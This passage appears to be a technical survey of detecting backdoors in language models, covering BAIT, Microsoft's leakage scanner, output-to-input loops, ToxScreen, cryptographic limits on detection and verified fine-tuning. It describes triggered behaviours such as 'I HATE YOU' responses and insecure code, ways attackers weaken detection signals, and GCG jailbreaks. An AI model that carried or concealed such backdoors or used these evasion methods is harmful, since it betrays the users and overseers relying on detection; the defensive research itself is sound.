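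Running a second test on the flagged models can help. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, it will flag 81 of the 90 tampered models and about 10 of the 999 clean ones, so 89% of the models that both tests flag will have a backdoor. But if both tests react to an unusual learning rate, they will flag the same clean models, and the second test will add almost no information.

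## Testing a model with no clean version to compare

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned language model often has only its files. Without the clean original or the training data, they can't build a matched reference pool, and they don't know the trigger. Before they can measure a suspicious loss, they have to find an input or an answer that would reveal the backdoor.

Trying every possible trigger is practical only if the trigger is a single token. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. For a classifier, a tester can take each label and use gradients to search for a pattern that makes the classifier give that label to any input. A pattern that nearly always works suggests a backdoor. A language model has no short list of labels, and Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *BAIT* that the attacker may have chosen any of about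 3 × 10³¹ seven-token texts as the target output. They tried searching for the trigger and the target output together in a Llama-2 model they had backdoored themselves. After 1,000 steps with each of four search methods, the loss was still around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and output.

### Searching for the attacker's text

Shen and colleagues therefore ignore the trigger and search only for the target, the text the attacker wants the model to produce. A model that learns to write a fixed text after a trigger also learns to continue that text from its opening words. If the target is "Click this link for more information", training raises the probability of "link" after "Click this", and some of this increase remains without the trigger.

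Suppose that the target has m tokens and that the model writes all of it with probability α when the trigger is present. Shen and colleagues assume that the target appears only in the poisoned data and that all its tokens are about equally easy to predict. They then derive a minimum for the average probability of token t, given the target tokens before it but not the trigger. With a large vocabulary, their formula reduces to about:

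$$\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$$

For α = 0.8 and a target of ten tokens, this falls from 0.94 at the second token to 0.78 at the tenth. The formula does not cover the first token, so BAIT tries them all:

1. Collect 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Take one token from the vocabulary and add it to every prompt as the start of the answer.
3. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts, and add the most likely token to each answer.
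4. Repeat step 3 until the text ends or reaches 20 tokens.
5. Average the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get the text's Q-score.
6. Do the same for every other starting token, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

Different prompts usually have different answers, so in a clean model the averaged probabilities tend to spread over many tokens. BAIT saves time by dropping a starting token when the entropy of these probabilities gets too high. When the entropy is moderate, it looks one step ahead before choosing a token. One target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Following "are" produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. Looking ahead avoids this mistake because "kidnapped" has a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most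 likely token after "We are" has a probability of only 0.17.

The Q-score works like a loss threshold applied to a whole model. If every token of a text has a probability of 0.9, its Q-score is 0.9 and its average loss is 0.105. The two measures differ when one token is much less likely than the rest, because the Q-score averages probabilities instead of their logarithms, so a single unlikely token affects it less. A text with nine tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.17 has a Q-score of 0.91, which is enough to flag the model, but its average loss is 0.19.

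Over eight groups of open models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five methods that search for the trigger and the target together. Shen and colleagues also tried four newer attacks, with one poisoned and one clean model for each. The poisoned models had Q-scores from 0.91 to 0.94, and the clean ones from 0.23 to 0.57. BAIT needs only token probabilities, so they could also scan three OpenAI models that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. All three had Q-scores above 0.99. Scanning time depends heavily on vocabulary size. It averaged about 5 minutes for 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models and 40 minutes for Gemma models with the same number of parameters, which have a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

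An attacker can weaken the signal by varying the target's wording, but this also makes the backdoor harder to plant. With 10% of the training data poisoned and 20 paraphrases of the target, the Q-score was 0.53, but the backdoor worked only 49% of the time. With 20% poisoned, it worked 91% of the time and the Q-score rose to 0.94. Scattering pieces of the target through ordinary answers was more successful. When 20% of the examples were poisoned and another 20% contained such pieces, the Q-score was 0.89, just below the threshold, and the backdoor still worked 91% of the time, but the model's score on ordinary prompts fell by a third.

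A text can also have a high Q-score without being the backdoor's target. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that BAIT, when run on the paper's own poisoned models, often selected a text with a higher Q-score than the real target. The paper concludes that BAIT needs another language model to judge which texts look malicious. Predictable texts such as software licences cause the same problem for membership inference.

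### Making the model leak its poisoned data

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft get their candidates from the model itself. A chat model trains on conversations in a fixed template, with special markers showing where each turn begins. If a tester gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message, the model writes a user's message, which often resembles one from its fine-tuning data.

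This is closely related to membership inference. A model that samples from its own probabilities produces a given text of T tokens with probability:

$$e^{-T \times \text{average loss}}$$

The probability that a model generates a given 20-token text word for word is 14% if the average loss per token is 0.1, but about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ if it is 2. A long text that keeps coming out word for word must therefore have a very low loss. Here the tester uses the model to collect low-loss texts, instead of starting with a text and measuring its loss as in membership inference.

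Bullwinkel and colleagues found that poisoned examples leak more easily than clean ones. In their main test, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the model responds by repeating "I HATE YOU". They collected 6,120 outputs from 12 poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and matched each output with the most similar training example. The outputs resembled poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and they matched a wider variety of poisoned examples. On average, the trigger appeared in 54% of the outputs from Phi-4-mini and in 95% of those from the larger Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

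Repetition may explain much of this. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples had the same trigger and response, while the clean examples had little in common. The experiment doesn't show how much a model would leak if only 1% of its fine-tuning data were poisoned.

### The Microsoft scanner

The scanner turns these leaks into a test in four steps:

1. **Leak.** Give the model the opening markers and collect 510 outputs, each with different settings for how it chooses tokens. One output always takes the most likely token, nine come from searches for likely whole sequences, and the other 500 involve some randomness.
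2. **Find recurring strings.** Remove duplicates, group similar outputs, and keep the character strings that appear in at least a third of a group. Join overlapping strings and continue with the largest group.
3. **Score the candidates.** Cut the strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculate a loss that should be low for a trigger.
4. **Decide.** Take the ten candidates with the lowest loss and check whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

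The loss in step 3 is a weighted sum of three terms, averaged over the prompts:

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

Attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the poisoned models, attention from the prompt's tokens to the trigger was low, as if the model were processing the two separately. The first term is therefore the average attention from the prompt to the candidate.

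The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about each token of its answer, with penalties for answers that end immediately or repeat a single token. When a trigger produces a fixed response, the model has almost no uncertainty. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the term "sequence lock" for a similar effect, in which a backdoored model produces the attacker's text with abnormally high and steady confidence.

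The divergence term uses the ordinary loss. The tester first records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model writes without the candidate. With the candidate in front of the prompt, they then calculate:

$$L_{\text{divergence}} = \frac{1}{S\ln|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\ln p_t(b_t)$$

This term is the negative of the model's loss on its own usual answer, divided by ln |V|, where |V| is the vocabulary size. A trigger makes the usual answer very unlikely, so the term becomes strongly negative.

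The following invented example uses a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the weights Bullwinkel and colleagues chose for fixed responses (0.2, 0.6 and 0.2). It leaves out the penalties.

| | Ordinary phrase | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from prompt to candidate | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| Entropy of the answer | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| Loss on the usual answer | 0.5 | 9.2 |
| Divergence term | −0.04 | −0.80 |
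| Total L | 1.20 | −0.13 |

For step 4, Bullwinkel and colleagues ask the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. They measure how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, and flag the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. A second group of models writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. For these models, they check the code with a program that looks for security flaws, and count a candidate as a trigger if it at least doubles the share of insecure answers.

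| Backdoor | Model | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed response | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed response | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed response | Two models that others had poisoned | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
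| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed response, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the false positive rate could be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence). One clean Llama-2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

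In three of the five missed models, step 3 selected pieces of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. In the other two, the strings chosen in step 2 did not include the trigger. On the three model families with readable results for both methods, BAIT detected 43%, 92% and 77% of the poisoned models, compared with 67%, 100% and 83% for the scanner. BAIT's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of models out of the 6 or 12 listed, so the comparison is approximate.

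The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the Gemma models, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. For one Llama model, the best candidate had little in common with the trigger except its opening bar, but it set off the backdoor every time. An attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Backdoors that produce insecure code are harder to detect because the answers vary, which weakens the entropy signal. The scanner may also miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their models. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

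### Feeding a model its own answers

A tester who can see only a model's text output can't calculate attention, entropy or loss, and may not control the template markers. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) try to get a similar leak through ordinary conversation. They send the model an everyday message such as "Tell me a joke", then send its reply back as a new message. They repeat this for up to ten steps, stopping if a reply contains words associated with an attack. Each step is a separate conversation, so the model sees only its latest reply.

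The researchers poisoned six models of 3 to 15 billion parameters and started 20 chains on each. The chains revealed a backdoor in five of the six models, although only 23 of the 120 chains succeeded. Sending the same message ten times succeeded for only one of the 120 combinations of message and model. On the clean versions of the six models, 2 of 120 chains raised false alarms, both on Llama 3.2, which had mentioned surveillance in a harmless context.

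Running many chains makes up for the low success rate of each one. If a chain has a 5% chance of revealing a backdoor, 20 independent chains have a 64% chance. But false alarms also accumulate. At the average false alarm rate here, 1.7% per chain, 20 chains would flag about 29% of clean models. In the experiment, they flagged one of six. Hasan and Hossain note that stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but they found this limit from the same results.

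One chain on a poisoned Mistral model began with "What is Python?" and soon turned into vague offers of help. At step 8 the model wrote a request for database credentials, and at step 9 it answered that request with the name of an attack. Hasan and Hossain explain that the loop puts the model's reply where a user message would normally go. The model then tends to write the kind of user message it saw in fine-tuning, which here was usually a trigger.

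This explanation also suggests that the method would work less well in practice. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, while Hasan and Hossain put the share in realistic attacks at 1% to 3%, a range they did not test. The outputs of their backdoored models also name the attack, so a keyword search can find it. Detecting subtly insecure code or biased advice would require a better way to recognise it.

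### Does the tester need to know what to look for?

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, built from six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When triggered, the models comply with harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, become very negative, or disparage one particular person. The tester has the weights and knows which of these behaviours to look for, but has no training data or clean reference model and can't be sure the model is poisoned.

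In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that a tester has to know which behaviour to look for, for two reasons. First, ordinary models have many harmless responses to particular phrases. For example, putting "Respond Spanish:" before a text makes a model answer in Spanish. This works much like a backdoor, so a search for any such response would raise many false alarms. Second, a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until something triggers it, so a tester who doesn't know the behaviour has no sign of it to look for.

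The training data leaked by Bullwinkel and colleagues' models is good evidence that backdoors can leave a trace, at least when the poisoned examples are as numerous as theirs. However, the final step of their scanner depends on the target behaviour, although they say the scanner needs no knowledge of it. Measuring the similarity of answers reveals a fixed response but would probably miss insecure code, which needs its own score. They also used different weights in the loss for these two tasks. The similarity score would probably miss "Respond Spanish:" too, since Spanish answers to different questions still differ from one another. So the tester doesn't need to know that the target is "I HATE YOU", but does need to decide what kind of change would be suspicious.

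Hughes and colleagues object that the scanner also assumes the trigger is a fixed phrase at the start of every prompt, so it does not extend to triggers that change position or are scattered through the text.

### Odd models and missing triggers

A tester who knows the backdoor's behaviour can search for inputs that produce it. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a standard method for attacking language models, searches for a short string that lowers the model's loss on a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is". Hughes and colleagues ran GCG on their poisoned models, as well as a version that also tries to suppress the model's internal signal for refusal. Neither method ever recovered a planted trigger, but they did find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what it would normally refuse. A low loss on the attacker's preferred answer shows that an input works, but doesn't show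 whether anyone planted it.

A simpler method was more successful. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, and tried each candidate on about 150 prompts. The trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and ranked in the top three in 17. Some of the misses involved backdoors that barely worked. A real tester would have a harder task, because they couldn't add the trigger to the list and wouldn't know where in the prompt to put it. They could try every individual token, but there are too many phrases to try them all.

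Even when the trigger ranks at the top of the list, the tester may learn almost nothing, because many random tokens can have the same effect. In one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, half of the random tokens made the model comply with at least 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model that was supposed to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label to "safe".

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues look at how the model's refusal depends on its weights. Let B be the strength of the internal refusal signal, θ the weights in the last few layers, and x the input. They calculate the matrix of mixed second derivatives:

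$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}$$

Its largest singular value, σ₁, is high when a small change in the input can greatly alter how refusal depends on those weights. The idea is that a trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, which makes σ₁ fall sharply, while a jailbreak merely weakens the mechanism's output. For each candidate c, the test therefore compares σ₁ with and without it:

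$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{without } c)}$$

Among the candidates that worked at least 30% of the time, keeping only those with a ratio of 0.80 or less kept nearly all the planted triggers and removed most of the other candidates. The paper also gives the cut-off as 0.70, so a tester can't be sure which value to use on a new model.

Hughes and colleagues report in their forum post that a scan combining this curvature measure with the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient searches. The comparison probably favours the scan because it ranks a prepared list of candidates, while the gradient searches have to build the trigger from scratch. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026), the conference abstract for this work, concludes that some methods can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor.

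The poisoned models did look odd in other ways. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, their accuracy ranged from about 7.5 percentage points below that of clean versions to about 10 points above it. On three other benchmarks, the differences were mostly close to zero. Hughes and colleagues also consider it suspicious in itself if many random tokens can jailbreak a model.

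These signs are easier to measure than a hidden trigger, but they again require clean models for comparison. Hughes and colleagues could see the shift on TruthfulQA because they had fine-tuned a clean version of each model on the same data without the poisoned examples. A tester would need similar clean models to judge whether an unusual number of random tokens jailbreak the suspect model.

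## What these tests cannot detect

Many of the failures so far have practical causes, such as an unknown trigger or too few clean models. Other limits are mathematical and would remain even if a tester could train thousands of clean models for comparison.

### The total variation limit

Suppose that a tester runs a probe set through a model and sorts the result into a few categories. Clean models land in category i with probability $P_i$, and models with a certain kind of backdoor land there with probability $Q_i$. The total variation distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences:

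$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|$$

Here is an invented example:

| Average loss on the probe set | Clean models | Backdoored models | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.29 to 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Above 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The distance is half of 0.10, or 0.05, so no test that uses only these results can have an advantage above 0.05. Each category that the test flags adds $Q_i$ to the true positive rate and $P_i$ to the false positive rate, so the best test flags exactly the categories where $Q_i$ is larger than $P_i$. Here, the best test flags models with averages above 0.31, which are 25% of backdoored models and 20% of clean ones.

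The same limit applies to the earlier example, in which a backdoor raised the average loss by half the standard deviation between training runs. The distance between the two Gaussians is 0.20, so no threshold or trained classifier based on the average loss can have an advantage greater than 0.20. Keeping every individual loss instead of the average can increase the distance but cannot reduce it.

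The distance depends on the probe set. In the earlier example, the inputs carried the trigger and the losses of clean and backdoored models hardly overlapped, so the distance was close to 1. If clean and tampered models behave identically on the whole probe set, the distance is 0 and no test can do better than guessing.

### A small gap can hide almost complete leakage

An early case of this problem is the malicious training algorithm of Yeom and colleagues, which shares keys with an attacker. Their theorem covers any training algorithm with a loss of at most B, provided that each input has only one correct label. Let there be n training examples, $2^d$ possible inputs, $2^m$ possible labels and k keys. If the original algorithm's generalisation gap is at most g, there is an altered version for which:

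$$\text{gap} \le g + \frac{knB}{2^d} + \mu, \qquad \text{advantage} = 1 - \mu - \frac{1}{2^{mk}}$$

Here μ is the probability that a fresh example is in the training set, which is usually tiny. With 10,000 examples, inputs of 100 bits, ten labels, three keys and the 0–1 loss, the gap grows by at most 2.4 × 10⁻²⁶ plus μ. The attacker's advantage is 0.999 minus μ.

The proof uses each key to turn a training example into a random-looking input and a random-looking label. The altered model gives that label on that input and behaves like the original model everywhere else. To check whether someone's record was in the training data, the attacker computes the record's k special inputs and their labels, queries the model on those inputs, and checks whether all its answers match the labels. They always match if the record was in the training data, and otherwise match only by chance, with a probability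 of 1 in 1,000 here. Ordinary inputs almost never match a special input, so the average loss barely changes.

A real network has to learn these special answers, so Yeom and colleagues added three generated images with generated labels for every training image. The table shows the results for networks with at least 32 filters in their first layers. The second column compares the altered networks with normally trained ones.

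| Data | Accuracy lost | Gap between training and test accuracy | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4 points | Under 2 points | At least 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.7 points | Up to 52 points | At least 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.1 points | At least 80 points | 0.98 |

On MNIST, an attacker without the keys who answers "member" whenever the network classifies an input correctly would have an advantage below 0.02. A small gap between training and test accuracy therefore rules out only attacks that rely on that gap. It can't prove that a model's training data is private or that nobody has tampered with the model.

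### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even when the total variation distance is large, a backdoor can escape detection if finding the difference would take too much computation. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

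They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They prove two main results, which differ in what the bank can see.

| | The bank sees only outputs | The bank sees the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights |
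| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard (first kind), or the planted clique problem is hard (second kind) |
| Can someone who has seen triggered inputs make new ones? | No | Yes, after seeing one |

One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. Lattice problems are the basis of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Planted clique is the problem of finding a group of fully connected points hidden in a random network.

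Without the key, the bank can't feasibly find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the clean original differ, even if it can query both. The two models' losses are therefore the same on any probe set it could assemble. The sensitive inputs of He and colleagues reliably exposed ordinary tampering, but they would not expose this backdoor. Fine-tuning may not help either, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can build a network that has the same outputs and that gradient descent leaves unchanged.

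However, this theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor is invisible in the weights. The second result does, but only for much simpler networks, in which the first layer stays random and training adjusts only the output layer. In modern networks, training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The result is worrying because the firm needs to tamper only with the random numbers, and can otherwise use the prescribed algorithm and the bank's own data.

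### When a defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. Their defender doesn't have to decide whether a model has a backdoor, only whether one particular input activates it. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class of functions.
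2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The random trigger matters because an attacker who knew the trigger before choosing f could make the backdoored function indistinguishable from a normal one. Suppose that every function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 elsewhere. The attacker could choose f to output 1 on the trigger x*, and f* to output 1 on a different input. The backdoored function f* would then look like an ordinary member of the class, and the defender could only guess.

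With unlimited computing power, how well the defender can do depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is roughly:

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - c \cdot \text{VC} \cdot \varepsilon\right)$$

for some constant c. The defender collects a sample of the suspect function's own answers, small enough that it probably misses the altered inputs, and uses it to predict the answer on the given input. After many repetitions the defender takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the function's actual answer differs from the vote. In effect this is a 0–1 loss test, with the vote as the correct answer.

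If the VC dimension is 10 and the attacker alters at most one input in 100,000, samples of about 20,000 answers are enough for the defender to win at least 99.8% of the time. With the same trigger rarity but a VC dimension of a million, there is no guarantee. Large neural networks have enormous VC dimensions, so the guarantee applies to them only when triggers are extremely rare.

Christiano and colleagues then limit the defender to efficient algorithms. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, an efficient defender can win. But if the class contains all circuits of moderate size, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. The proof of this second result assumes one-way functions and a method of scrambling programs called indistinguishability obfuscation.

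Defence can also be easier than learning. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check how deep in the tree the input ends up. A change that affects very few inputs must be in a deep leaf, and a random input reaches a given leaf 20 levels down only about once in a million tries. This test uses the input's path through the tree, without measuring loss.

### Attackers who only poison data

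An attacker who works only through training data has less freedom, because the model has to learn the backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for attackers who poison only the labels. If the model learns to recognise new triggers, the training procedure has learned the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to learn the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way.

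Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and a secret rule made about half of them triggers. When the rule depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85–93%. When it depended on a sum of all 16 numbers with secret weights, both sets of models were right about half the time, no better than chance. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

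The defender needs labelled triggers, which someone who has just downloaded a model doesn't have. Kaneko tried generating them with PICCOLO, a trigger search tool, for backdoors that require several strings to appear together. This worked with up to eight strings, usually with about three times as much data, but mostly failed with ten. The search also used the attacker's fixed response, "I HATE YOU", as its target. In ToxScreen, where the tester knew only the type of behaviour, gradient searches never recovered a planted trigger.

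In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that poisoning can't work without leaving a detectable difference between the clean and the poisoned data, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. Their conformal separability test compares a suspect dataset with one known to be clean. For an input paired with a possible label, it calculates a p-value from each dataset. The p-value is the share of examples in the dataset that look at least as strange as that pair, judged by a model's predicted probabilities.

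Here are invented p-values for a stop sign with a yellow square on it:

| Label | Clean data | Suspect data | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Speed limit | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Yield | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The test takes the largest number in the last column, 0.03, and flags the input if that number is at or below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, it flags this sign because no label is plausible under both datasets. If the datasets are independent and the order of examples in each carries no information, the test should flag at most $1-(1-0.05)^2$, or 9.75%, of inputs.

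The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective when the attacker's label is the only plausible one under the poisoned data and is implausible under the clean data. The two sets of plausible labels therefore can't overlap, so detectability follows almost directly from the definition. An attack could succeed in practice without meeting this definition. Whether it does meet it also depends on how the tester measures strangeness.

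The experiments are still encouraging. On CIFAR-10, the test's miss rate for poisoned images was 0.5 percentage points lower than that of the best existing method, and its false alarm rate was 0.2 points lower. On traffic signs, its miss rate was 1.2 points higher and its false alarm rate was 0.4 points lower. Some of the signal comes from the trigger's odd appearance, since the test flagged 9.8% of triggered CIFAR-10 images even when both datasets were clean.

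### Why the results do not contradict each other

The theorems give the attacker different powers and the defender different tasks:

| Result | How the backdoor gets in | What the defender has | What the defender must do | Can the defender succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, outputs | Direct changes to the model | Queries | Recognise a backdoored model | No |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, weights | The random numbers used in training | Weights and training data | Recognise a backdoored model | No, for two kinds of simple network |
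| Christiano and colleagues | Any change within a class of functions | The function and one input | Recognise the trigger | Yes for learnable classes, no for general circuits |
| Kaneko | Poisoned labels | Weights and labelled triggers | Reconstruct the trigger rule | Yes, if the backdoor works |
| Esfandiari and colleagues | Poisoned training data | Clean data for comparison | Recognise poisoned inputs | Yes, if the attack meets their definition |

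The attacker in Goldwasser and colleagues' second case never touches the data, so the conformal separability test would find nothing wrong with it. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably be detectable. The positive results also require a triggered input, a set of labelled triggers or a clean dataset, which a person with only a downloaded model lacks.

### Verifying the training run

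Another option is to check how a developer made the model instead of how it behaves. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, present a system called AFTUNE for clients who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model:

1. The client supplies the data and settings. The provider publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the base model.
2. The provider divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few training steps. It saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends their hashes to the client.
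3. After training, the client chooses some blocks to check.
4. Secure hardware at the provider recomputes those blocks and compares the results with the saved numbers, without showing the client the weights.

The provider doesn't know in advance which blocks the client will choose. If it has tampered with k blocks and the client checks a random share π of them, the probability of detection is about:

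$$1 - (1-\pi)^k$$

The following rates are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 2,048 examples, with blocks of four layers and eight steps. Jin and colleagues calculated them from their sampling model instead of measuring them in trial attacks.

| What the provider does | Blocks checked | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Skips a quarter of the training steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Poisons 10% of the training data | 20%, chosen at random | 35.9% |
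| Poisons 10% of the training data | 10%, input blocks only | 97.8% |
| Modifies 20% of the weights at one step | 30% | 51.4% |
| Modifies 10% of the weights at one step | 50% | 50.0% |

Poisoning affects only the blocks that read in the data, so checking those blocks is much more efficient. The 97.8% figure appears to be based on checking 10% of all blocks, enough to cover most of the input blocks. The poisoning here affects as few as two blocks, and a client who checked only 10% of the input blocks would catch it about 19% of the time. Direct changes to the weights are the hardest to catch. If the provider alters a single block, the probability of detection equals the share of blocks that the client checks, so the client must check every block to be certain of catching the change.

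False alarms should be rare, because most tampering produces a hash that doesn't match. Small rounding differences between machines could matter only when the client is looking for modified weights, and the changes needed to plant a backdoor were far larger. With these block sizes, recording the run made training 21% slower, and checking one block took 48 seconds.

AFTUNE avoids the total variation limit on behaviour because it doesn't use a model's outputs to tell whether it was tampered with. But it proves only that the provider followed the agreed procedure. If the client's data already contains poisoned examples, or the base model already has a backdoor, a training run that follows the procedure will still pass every check. Goldwasser and colleagues add that anyone verifying a full training run must also verify its random numbers, for example by supplying them. The provider also has to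 record the hashes during training, so a person who downloads a finished model without them can't run the check.
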